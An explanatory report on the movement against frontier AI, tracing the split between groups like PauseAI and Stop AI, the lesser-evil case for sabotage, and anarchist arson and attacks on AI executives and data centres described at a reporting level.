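# Radical opposition to AI development and the lesser-evil case for sabotage

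## What counts as radical opposition to AI, and what does a lesser-evil claim say?

Radical opposition to AI is the small part of the resistance to artificial intelligence that accepts illegal or extreme means of stopping its development. The wider resistance to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the projects that build them) relies mainly on lobbying, petitions and marches. But a few campaigners have barricaded the doors of AI companies and deliberately risked arrest, anarchist cells have set fire to a data-centre building site and to power cables, and in April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the home of a chief executive. Some of the people who commit or admire such acts defend them as a lesser evil than what they believe AI will bring.

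### Who opposes AI

The best-known opponents of frontier AI fear that it could kill everyone, but even people in their circles want different things. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic in the city attended by a couple of dozen people worried about AI. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, favoured better cybersecurity and international cooperation, and thought there were enough reasons to slow down without invoking the end of the world. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and legal liability for AI companies. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

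Many more people object to the ways AI affects them directly. Residents complain that data centres strain the local power grid and water supply, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites polls in which most Americans oppose building more of them. Authorities in places including San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. Workers dispute the use of AI in their jobs, and students have booed mentions of it at graduation ceremonies. Writers, actors and artists accuse companies of training models on their work without permission. Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, includes this grievance in its demands. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* also lists housing campaigners and schoolchildren among the opponents. Some of these groups have begun to act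 together. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced a joint declaration of principles by labour unions, faith groups, conservative media voices and progressive organisations.

Other radicals oppose technology as such and see AI as only the newest part of a much older wrong. Insurrectionary anarchists, who favour clandestine attacks by small cells, see technology as the tool that states and a "techno-elite" use to watch and control everyone else. Anarcho-primitivists want to return to pre-industrial life. Violent environmentalists attack technology in defence of nature, and eco-fascists on the far right have joined in.

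These people probably do not all oppose the same thing. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that placards at anti-AI protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, and argue that "AI" does not refer to a single class of objects. A resident who blocks a data centre may be content to see it built in the next county, but moving it would not help someone who expects AI to cause human extinction.

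### The extinction premise

The strongest version of the lesser-evil claim depends on extinction risk, the claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. The activist group Stop AI argues that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than any one person across all domains. Once such a system can do AI research better than the best human expert, it could redesign itself repeatedly until it far exceeds all human intelligence, and nobody could then switch it off. No experiment can prove that it would never pursue goals incompatible with human survival, just as humans have wiped out many less intelligent species in pursuit of their own goals. The group concludes that nobody should ever build it. Every step is open to dispute. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), issued by a group that campaigns for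 a temporary halt, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that concern about advanced AI is the consensus among the field's foremost experts. Luccioni and LaCroix counter that superintelligence does not exist and may never come, and that companies profit from the alarm because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful. The fear could be useful to the companies and still be justified, but its usefulness is a good reason to discount their own warnings as evidence, and Stop AI relies heavily on those warnings.

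### From lobbying to attacks on people

A movement's moderate wing keeps to lawful means, while its radical wing accepts illegal or extreme ones. By this definition, a person can belong to the radical wing without ever hurting anyone or damaging property.

Lobbying is the mildest of the tactics in use. In April 2026 Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, travelled to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Lawful protest is slightly more forceful. In February 2026 protesters marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* puts the turnout at more than 300. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account from the organisers' side, calls it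 the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI.

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking by people who accept arrest. AI safety campaigners had traditionally worked from the inside, through laboratories, think tanks and government advisers. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes Stop AI's preference for civil disobedience as a break with that approach, modelled on the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Stop AI's members barricade company entrances. Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, went to jail in San Francisco in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, issued after an earlier arrest.

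Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property or systems in order to stop an activity. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a clear case from November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to the building site of an AI data centre at Meudon, outside Paris. In its communiqué, the cell accused the operator of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. The claim of responsibility for an attack on Berlin's power cables two months later cited fossil fuels and the electricity that AI consumes. Both statements concern what people are already doing with technology. A saboteur can therefore argue that sabotage is the lesser evil without believing that AI will cause human extinction.

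Attacks on people are the most extreme form of opposition. In April 2026, a firebomb struck the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the 20-year-old whom prosecutors accuse of throwing it has pleaded not guilty, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

Extreme aims and extreme means do not always go together. Stop AI rejects violence, yet it wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model and eventually to forbid any neural network that takes more than 10¹² arithmetic operations to train. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10²⁵ operations, ten trillion times as many. By contrast, the unknown person who fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis city councillor's front door in April 2026 left a note reading "No data centers", which a residents' association might also demand.

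### Is damage to property violence?

Almost every group in the movement promises nonviolence, but whether that promise rules out sabotage depends on whether damaging property counts as violence. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Nobody attacked a person in either case. Luccioni and LaCroix call such acts property damage and say the media sometimes report them as "physical violence".

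People who reserve the word "violence" for attacks on people can argue that breaking a window is a different kind of wrong from breaking someone's skull, and that using one word for both helps anyone who wants to discredit a protest. The case for applying the word to property damage as well is that such damage tends to lead to people being harmed. Fires spread, and power cuts affect uninvolved people. Marcou (2021), in *Violence, Communication, and Civil Disobedience*, recalls four opponents of the Vietnam War who set off a bomb on university grounds after hours in 1970 and accidentally killed a graduate student who was working late.

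Marcou, a legal philosopher, defines violence as the application of force by someone who intends to cause harm or is reckless about causing it. This includes an arsonist who hopes that a building is empty but does not take care to find out. Marcou counts damage to property as violence, but he denies that violence always disqualifies an act as civil disobedience. He sees civil disobedience as an attempt to communicate, and he thinks that targeted, symbolic damage to property can serve that purpose, while an attack on a person never could. He allows that even extensive sabotage by environmental groups, or "ecotage", might qualify. He is only classifying these acts, and he expressly sets aside whether any of them is morally justified. His account of civil disobedience is also looser than the usual one, because it does not require protesters to accept punishment. Under the usual account, a saboteur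 who acts in secret and escapes is not engaged in civil disobedience, whatever the damage communicates.

Whether sabotage counts as violence makes no practical difference to PauseAI. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* forbids physical and verbal aggression and does not mention property, but it also requires protesters to obey all applicable laws, which rules out sabotage. Stop AI breaks laws on purpose, so it cannot rule out sabotage on the same grounds. Its written proposal endorses everything "short of violence" and commits the group to condemning anyone who turns violent. The group counts attacks on property as violence, although the proposal does not say so explicitly. The roadblocks and barricades that the proposal recommends obstruct a business without breaking anything.

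Deliberately damaging other people's property is a crime whether or not it is called violence, and legal texts differ on that label. The United States Code includes force against property in its general definition of a "crime of violence". Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 uses "violence" for people and "damage" for property, but under the Act serious property damage can amount to terrorism if the aim is to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political cause. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines terrorism more narrowly. Its definition, as reported by Exame, requires an intent to kill, so arson at a deserted building site would not qualify.

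### Anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath and author of *Stop the Machines*, has done the most to define the extreme end of this opposition. In his account, anti-technology extremists see technology as a single complex system that threatens the existence of humanity and the planet, and they turn to violence because they believe time is running out. They believe that the system "is beyond reform and cannot be changed", as he put it in a talk covered in *Anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2025), and that the only way to dismantle it is to speed up its collapse. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also describes the eradication of technology as their ultimate goal.

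The attackers hope to inspire imitators by targeting researchers and executives, and to hasten the collapse by targeting power lines, data centres and railways.

Lubrano sorts the grievances behind this outlook into three dimensions, which ICCT, the counter-terrorism institute that published his 2026 analysis, sets out as threats to three sorts of security:

- **Material:** technology changes how people produce things and puts particular trades and professions at risk. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has a material grievance.
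- **Ontological:** technology wears away people's ties to one another and to nature, and with them their sense of who they are. Stop AI's worry that people who enjoyed their work will lose their purpose in life belongs here.
- **Existential:** technology endangers the survival of humanity. The London marchers who spoke of extinction were voicing this fear.

ICCT finds a particularly violent strain of extremism in the existential dimension, which overlaps with concern about extinction risk. But sharing a fear with Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who killed three people in a campaign against industrial society, does not make someone an extremist. Under Lubrano's definition, an extremist must also regard technology as a whole as irredeemable and be willing to use violence against it. Most people who fear extinction from AI object to one line of research, and many of them work in the technology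 industry. Even an attacker who acts from that fear alone may not meet the definition, since someone might be willing to kill over AI without objecting to railways or vaccines. Lubrano nevertheless counts the attack on Altman as anti-technology terrorism, and allows that such violence can come from individuals with no tie to any ideology or network.

He stresses that most critics of technology are not extremists and that not every radical is violent, since some movements pursue the dismantling of the entire technological system by legal or nonviolent means. If most Americans oppose new data centres, an investigator can learn almost nothing from opposition alone about who will commit arson. CSIS thinks hostility to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but it found the opposition predominantly peaceful and saw no sign of a coordinated campaign. The Lowy Institute warns that treating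 all critics as a single group would damage both policy and democratic debate, and Lubrano adds that it would seem to confirm the extremists' story of surveillance and oppression.

### The lesser-evil claim

Under a lesser-evil justification of sabotage, a normally wrong act, such as destroying a company's property, becomes permissible when it prevents a much greater harm. Applied to AI, the claim is that frontier AI threatens human extinction or some other catastrophe, so wrecking the means of building it is the lesser evil.

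The legal counterpart of a lesser-evil claim is the necessity defence, a plea that the accused committed a crime to avert a greater and imminent harm. The same weighing of harms also appears in arguments for measures other than sabotage. Stop AI urges governments to impose its limit on computing power quickly, even if essential systems fail as a result, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". It defends its barricades similarly, arguing that criminal records will not matter if everyone is dead. But it does not extend this argument to violence, which it says "will not work".

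## How did the campaign against frontier AI divide into moderate and radical groups?

The campaign against frontier AI gained a radical wing in 2024, when two PauseAI activists founded Stop AI after PauseAI refused to let them break the law. An older disagreement about protest itself lay behind that quarrel. Most of the people who first feared an AI catastrophe had never wanted to protest, and some still argue with the activists about whether it helps.

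### Insiders and activists

For years, people working on AI safety deliberately avoided engaging the public. They believed that a small group of very capable people could solve the problem without outside help, and they feared that publicity would start a race to build the dangerous systems. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, calls that fear reasonable in hindsight. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide readership in 2014 and helped motivate OpenAI's founders to start the company.

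Working from the inside brought results for a time. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites as examples President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency rules, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading laboratories to test models. Safety advocates also got testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act of 2024, and researchers inside the companies won substantial computing power for safety work. Much of this proved fragile, as President Trump rescinded Biden's order and the EU began to weaken and delay its Act.

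Activists say the insiders trusted the wrong people. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, compares AI companies to Exxon, which misled the public about fossil fuels, and complains that some safety advocates still sort the companies into good and bad. Another worry is that a laboratory's safety team makes it look responsible while it carries on as before. Some insiders share these doubts. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts on what their field was getting wrong, "being too insular" was among the most common complaints. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

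The case against protest is that it could ruin insiders' two assets, the credibility of experts and a vague public sympathy for regulation. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects a mass movement to settle on crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and he does not want serious organisations associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, says people in AI safety and the wider opposition already cannot agree on subjects such as data centres' water use.

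Polling supports both sides. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that fear of extinction will never draw large protests, so people who hold that fear need allies who care about jobs, children and surveillance. He says Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and organised groups will shape the law. But a coalition can drop its least popular demand, and Leicht expects this coalition to drop extinction risk. His objection is hard to dismiss for someone who cares mainly about extinction.

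Lobbyists can be as hostile to the AI safety establishment as people who march. ControlAI, founded in 2023, holds no demonstrations and has persuaded British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk. But its strategy document contains more than 500 words attacking the AI safety field's main funder, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

### From the pause letter to PauseAI

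In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, including Elon Musk. The companies did not stop, but the letter publicized a worry held by insiders and attached a short, clear demand to it.

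Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months later and took the name from the letter. Goldman recounts that the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It grew into a network of national groups, with PauseAI US as a separate organisation under Holly Elmore. By September 2025 PauseAI counted more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and had just received money from the Future of Life Institute.

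Meindertsma's group broke with the insiders over publicity, but its best-known national leaders came from the same circles. Elmore holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had been active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. That movement supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is an AI safety researcher. Many members like technology. When the newsletter Transformer described the protest groups as opponents of AI, PauseAI supporters objected that they opposed only artificial general intelligence, and Transformer added a clarification.

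### The split over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and found they both wanted to use civil disobedience. Reichstadter had years of practice. UnHerd reports that in 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's office over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

PauseAI expelled the two men. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US later explained in a statement, reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that its leadership had refused to let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner that year, but PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

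Their official goals also differ, since Stop AI wants a permanent ban and PauseAI wants a halt until somebody knows how to build the systems safely. This difference probably mattered less than the law-breaking. PauseAI's halt would never end if nobody learned how, and in September 2025 PauseAI deleted the word "temporary" from its demand because some readers thought it implied a short wait. Elmore appeared in a 2024 documentary holding a sign that read "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", a statement Stop AI's founders could have agreed with.

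By February 2025 the two groups' methods had diverged widely. PauseAI coordinated demonstrations in several countries, including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, around an AI summit in France. On 22 February Stop AI members chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. Officers arrested three people, including Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a jury convicted in 2026.

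By then Stop AI was also quarrelling with potential allies. That same month one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent scientists to warn of extinction. The group has even criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for longer than almost anyone that superintelligence would kill everybody. PauseAI's leaders had criticised the insiders for being too close to the companies, but Stop AI treated many of the insiders as accomplices.

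### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Within a week Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. They wanted the companies to end the race to artificial general intelligence.

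Trazzi, who cited Gandhi's fasts as his model, had been to a PauseAI protest and found it too small and brief to bother anybody. He told Transformer that a company gives way to people who come back every day and are "actually being annoying". He and Reichstadter addressed the laboratories, whereas climate hunger strikers had usually addressed governments. This approach makes sense only if a laboratory might be shamed into stopping while its competitors continue.

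Neither company answered. Trazzi stopped after a week. Gazetteer SF reports in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, until, in his words, his "body was beginning to shut down". The strikers got press coverage on both sides of the Atlantic.

The moderates had objected to crime in 2024, but not to personal sacrifice. A hunger strike is extreme but lawful, so PauseAI could admire a man whose methods it had rejected a year before. PauseAI said it was not behind the strikes and was unsure which tactics work best, but it expressed "a huge amount of respect" for the strikers.

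### Stop AI loses its founders

Reichstadter was no longer in Stop AI when he began his fast. UnHerd reports that he left in August 2025 "amid internal disputes", without saying what they were about. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders during 2025. The break cannot have been complete, because Reichstadter spoke beside Kaufmyn on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall at the start of her trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

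Kirchner's departure was much uglier, and it began with an argument about wording. Stop AI had carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". In the autumn of 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted a less frightening message because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". At a planning meeting in November, Kirchner argued with the others over the text for a coming demonstration and walked out.

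The account of what followed comes largely from Hall and his colleagues. They say that Kirchner came back asking for the group's money, hit Hall several times in the head when Hall refused, and later said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI also alleged that he had wanted to buy weapons. Kirchner apologised, and the group expelled him. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers, including worried members of Stop AI, warned the police about him. Goldman reports that callers accused Kirchner of threatening to "murder people" at the offices, though Stop AI members told UnHerd that they knew of no specific threat.

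Kirchner then disappeared. He missed a court date, and his bicycle and camping gear were gone from his home. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. No court has tested the allegations against him. Friends say he was under great strain and consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister.

After the lockdown, PauseAI US repeated that it had nothing to do with Stop AI. Its caution in 2024 now looked prudent, although Kirchner's colleagues in Stop AI had also rejected violence and had expelled him over it. The radical group had accepted illegal but not violent methods from the start, and the affair pushed it to become milder.

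### Where the groups stood in 2026

Stop AI spent the following months rebuilding. Members of Extinction Rebellion coached the group on looking after its own people. Stop AI ended 2025 with a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for every human life, including those of AI company employees. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders. Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told UnHerd that the group now talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs alongside extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom".

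Stop AI, the best-known radical group, remained tiny. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that about 20 people turned up when Kaufmyn announced her sentence in June. She said that she and her fellow organisers were turning from AI executives to the city's legislators, "the ones that need to stop those companies". The group was moving towards the moderates' tactic of petitioning politicians.

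Other people took up civil disobedience. On 10 August 2026 police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In Britain Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, announced the launch of Pull the Plug, a group that wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI affects their lives.

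Moderates and radicals still met at lawful events. In March 2026 Trazzi organised a march called Stop the AI Race to the offices of AI companies in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Elmore gave a speech and Stop AI took part, although PauseAI US insists that the organisations do not work together. The protesters made the modest request that each chief executive promise to pause if all the others did.

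### The middle moves, and the moderates split

Insiders also began appealing to the public. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. Soares toured to promote their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spoke at the March protest. In February they hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices. Transformer interprets this as an admission by some of the most prominent insiders that they cannot succeed alone.

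Alarm also came from within the companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. The company then said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. A year earlier, Reichstadter had fasted for a month outside Amodei's offices without receiving a reply.

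Amodei stopped short of the activists' programme, since pacing development is a weaker measure than pausing it and much weaker than banning it permanently. An executive may also have commercial reasons for wanting rivals to slow down. But in 2023, believing that somebody should hold frontier AI back had marked a person as an activist, and now the heads of the two best-known laboratories were saying so publicly. Slowing down had become a respectable goal, although activists who blocked doors to pursue it were still breaking the law.

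This shift made it harder for the moderates to agree on how to treat people in the industry. Around September 2026, PauseAI disowned the leadership of PauseAI US in an announcement titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. It objected to Elmore's habit of condemning people as well as their actions. "We do not make humans the problem," PauseAI said, and it called attacks on character incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also argued on strategic grounds that the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind and would back a pause if campaigners made it easy to join them.

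Elmore thinks politeness is the mistake, and that it is wrong to work for an AI company, defend one, or keep friends who have a stake in disempowering or destroying humanity. She had also called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. In the discussion beneath the announcement, some readers took this as a call for state violence, or at least for punishing people under laws that did not exist when they acted. Others replied that a trial is the civilised alternative to violence, and that anyone who believes a company is building a doomsday machine should want its managers in court.

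Several of PauseAI's sympathisers thought that it had weakened its case by invoking nonviolence. Harsh words are not violence, and a movement that forbids judging character will struggle to explain why an executive who has broken promises should not be trusted again. PauseAI's tactical argument is better, because a safety researcher inside a laboratory can give campaigners evidence to put before politicians, but is unlikely to do so for people who promise to put her on trial. Both sides of this dispute belong to the moderate wing, since Elmore insists on obeying the law. She had expelled others in 2024 for wanting to go too far, two years before PauseAI disowned her for her tone.

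### Why the movement split

Sociologists have offered several explanations for why earlier movements split. In 1966 Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that organisations that demand a lot of their members split more readily, and that a mixed membership leads to factions. In 1997 Deborah Balser, who studied organisations including the environmental group Earth First!, added outside pressures such as closed political channels and competition for support. Donatella della Porta, who studied left-wing militants in Italy and Germany, showed how small, committed groups grow more extreme once they cut themselves off from everyone else.

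Disagreement over tactics explains the 2024 split best. Elmore, PauseAI US and UnHerd's account of Stop AI's founders all attribute it to two PauseAI members wanting to take illegal action, which PauseAI forbade. Differences of background probably made the disagreement harder to settle, since people who had already been jailed for other causes were unlikely to see an arrest as a disgrace. Elmore and Miller came out of effective altruism, while Reichstadter's political background was in protests on bridges and fences. Kaufmyn met Stop AI's founders at a pro-Palestinian protest outside an air base, and she regards the fight over AI as a fight against corporate power.

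Stop AI's later troubles fit Zald and Ash's point about demanding organisations. The group asked people to risk prison, could gather only about 20, and lost both founders in one year. PauseAI asks far less of its members and has lasted longer, though its split with the American group shows that less demanding organisations can divide too.

Blocked political access only partly explains the division. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the institutions behind them. It starts from the observation that people turn to adversarial means when cooperative routes such as consultation fail or do not exist. The adversarial means it covers are mostly complaints, lawsuits, public protests and press campaigns, so this pattern explains PauseAI better than it explains a group that chains doors.

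The timing also makes it harder to attribute the split to the failure of moderate campaigning. When Kirchner and Reichstadter left PauseAI in 2024, Biden's executive order on AI was still in force and the EU had just passed its AI Act. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that year after AI companies opposed it, which persuaded some in the field that moderation doesn't work. But most of the policy reversals came later, as did a network of political funds, backed by investors and AI executives, that claims to have raised $140 million. Even then, some lawmakers listened to campaigners. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a bill, after PauseAI volunteers and many others had lobbied against it, and 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter to Google DeepMind.

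Lack of time may have mattered more than lack of access to politicians. Miller finds encouragement in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. That campaign took 20 years from the founding of its committee to the Act of 1807, and ending slavery itself took three more decades. Somebody who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot wait that long, even if politicians are willing to listen.

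There is little sign that rivalry over members or money caused the 2024 split. Kirchner's alleged demand for Stop AI's funds in 2025 was about one man's access to a small group's account. By 2026 money was a more plausible source of trouble. According to a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter had funding only until the middle of the year, and its parent organisation told donors that its own money would run out in October. Elmore complained in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she had spent a lot of time answering questions for an effective altruist donation vote and ranked well, but won no prize money. She predicted that the movement, if it survives, will split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry. Humans in Control, founded in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election, began looking for volunteers and donors among the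 same people.

One participant in the discussion of PauseAI's break with Elmore suggested that PauseAI was afraid of upsetting funders. By this account, a large funder had refused to support any advocacy, or anything resembling a call for violence, and PauseAI had become anxious to look harmless. PauseAI gave other reasons, and the claim is unproven. If it is right, the break came less from groups competing for the same donation than from one group's worry that another's reputation would hurt its own funding.

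Della Porta's account of isolation only partly fits the Kirchner affair. The militants she describes radicalised together, usually under police pressure, as their group became more isolated. Stop AI was becoming more open when Kirchner left. It had elected a gentler leader and was broadening its message, and it later sought advice from other campaigners. By his colleagues' account, Kirchner gave up on nonviolence after losing an argument to people who were becoming more moderate, and he left alone.

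## What sabotage and violence has been linked to opposition to AI?

Most of the known attacks linked to opposition to AI are arson against property in Europe, claimed by anarchists who had often attacked other technology before. In April 2026, attackers in the United States struck the homes of a city councillor and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The only reported link to the groups that quarrelled over civil disobedience in 2024 is that the man accused of firebombing Altman's home had posted messages on a PauseAI forum.

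### Arson by European anarchists

In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to an Equinix data-centre site at Meudon, where the company was building what it called an Artificial Intelligence Campus to supply the power and cooling that AI training needs. The cell accused Equinix of working with companies that make AI surveillance tools and weapons for use in Gaza and at borders. Lubrano reports no injuries or arrests and gives no estimate of the damage.

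On 3 January 2026, members of the anarchist network Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) set fire to power cables in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, according to the grid operator's figures in Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026). Engineers reconnected roughly 10,000 households within a day, but most of the rest had no power until 7 January. It was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War.

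In its statement, the group condemned fossil fuels, AI's demand for electricity, and digital systems, which it said made it easier for the authorities to control people. It apologised to poorer residents and said it had deliberately chosen wealthy districts. In a second statement, on 8 January, it expressed regret at the effect on ordinary Berliners and said it would have acted in warmer weather had it known the full consequences. Anyone who defends sabotage as a lesser evil has to estimate the harm it will do, and by its own account the Volcano Group underestimated that harm.

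The group's name dates from 2011, when saboteurs damaged railway equipment in Berlin. They said they did it because the railway helped the German state project military force and move nuclear technology. People using the name have since claimed attacks on power lines, transformers, radio stations and the electricity supply of Tesla's production sites. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks. The most prominent, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory in Grünheide for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

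On 6 January, German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation into the blackout. Police had still not identified or arrested any members, 15 years after the first attack. The authorities believe the network is decentralised. After the blackout, people who said they belonged to the original group of 2011 published a separate statement, so the 13 attacks may be the work of several groups that share a name. The sabotage began long before AI companies needed so much electricity, so although AI has given the attackers a new reason for it, AI probably did not cause them to start.

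On 7 April 2026, anarchists used incendiary devices at the building site of a new technology centre for the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. The same day, others attacked electrical facilities that supply arms factories around Bourges, in central France. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the ties between technology, research and war. Police had arrested a 26-year-old resident of Rome four days earlier for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. Lubrano says the man held anarcho-primitivist beliefs and ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, on which he allegedly encouraged attacks.

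Several anarchist attacks in 2025 were anti-technology violence in Lubrano's sense, but little of this violence was clearly about AI. Arsonists cut power for days to tens of thousands of households around Adlershof, a technology park on the edge of Berlin, and caused tens of millions of euros in damage. A fire during the Cannes Film Festival left about 160,000 homes without electricity, and the people who claimed responsibility said they had also wanted to hit technology factories nearby. In several European cities that spring, anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships, which they saw as symbols of surveillance and of environmental harm disguised as green innovation. Many other people were demonstrating against Tesla at the time because of Elon Musk's work for the US government, and observers could not easily tell the two campaigns apart.

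### The shooting in Indianapolis

An attacker fired at the front door of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in his district. Gibson had publicly supported the project, while residents objected to its water and electricity use and to the pollution. Police called the shooting a targeted attack and the FBI joined the investigation, but according to Exame there was no known arrest by late October.

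The only published evidence of a motive is the note reading "No data centers", which the attacker left under the doormat. Its timing and wording suggest anger about a local building project. Neither shows whether the attacker lived in the district or had any opinion about AI beyond its data centers.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack and allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Less than an hour after the fire, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come "to burn it down and kill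 anyone inside". Police say he was carrying incendiary devices, kerosene and a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. According to Exame, the document also advocated killing the chief executives and investors of AI companies.

California prosecutors have charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, as well as attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and destruction of property with explosives, which carries up to 20. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. He has also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges.

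His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime, at best". She says in Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026) that he has autism and was in an acute mental health crisis. She told the court he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor complained that the defence had handed over a doctor's report with most of it blacked out, and Ward replied that the prosecution was not yet entitled to more.

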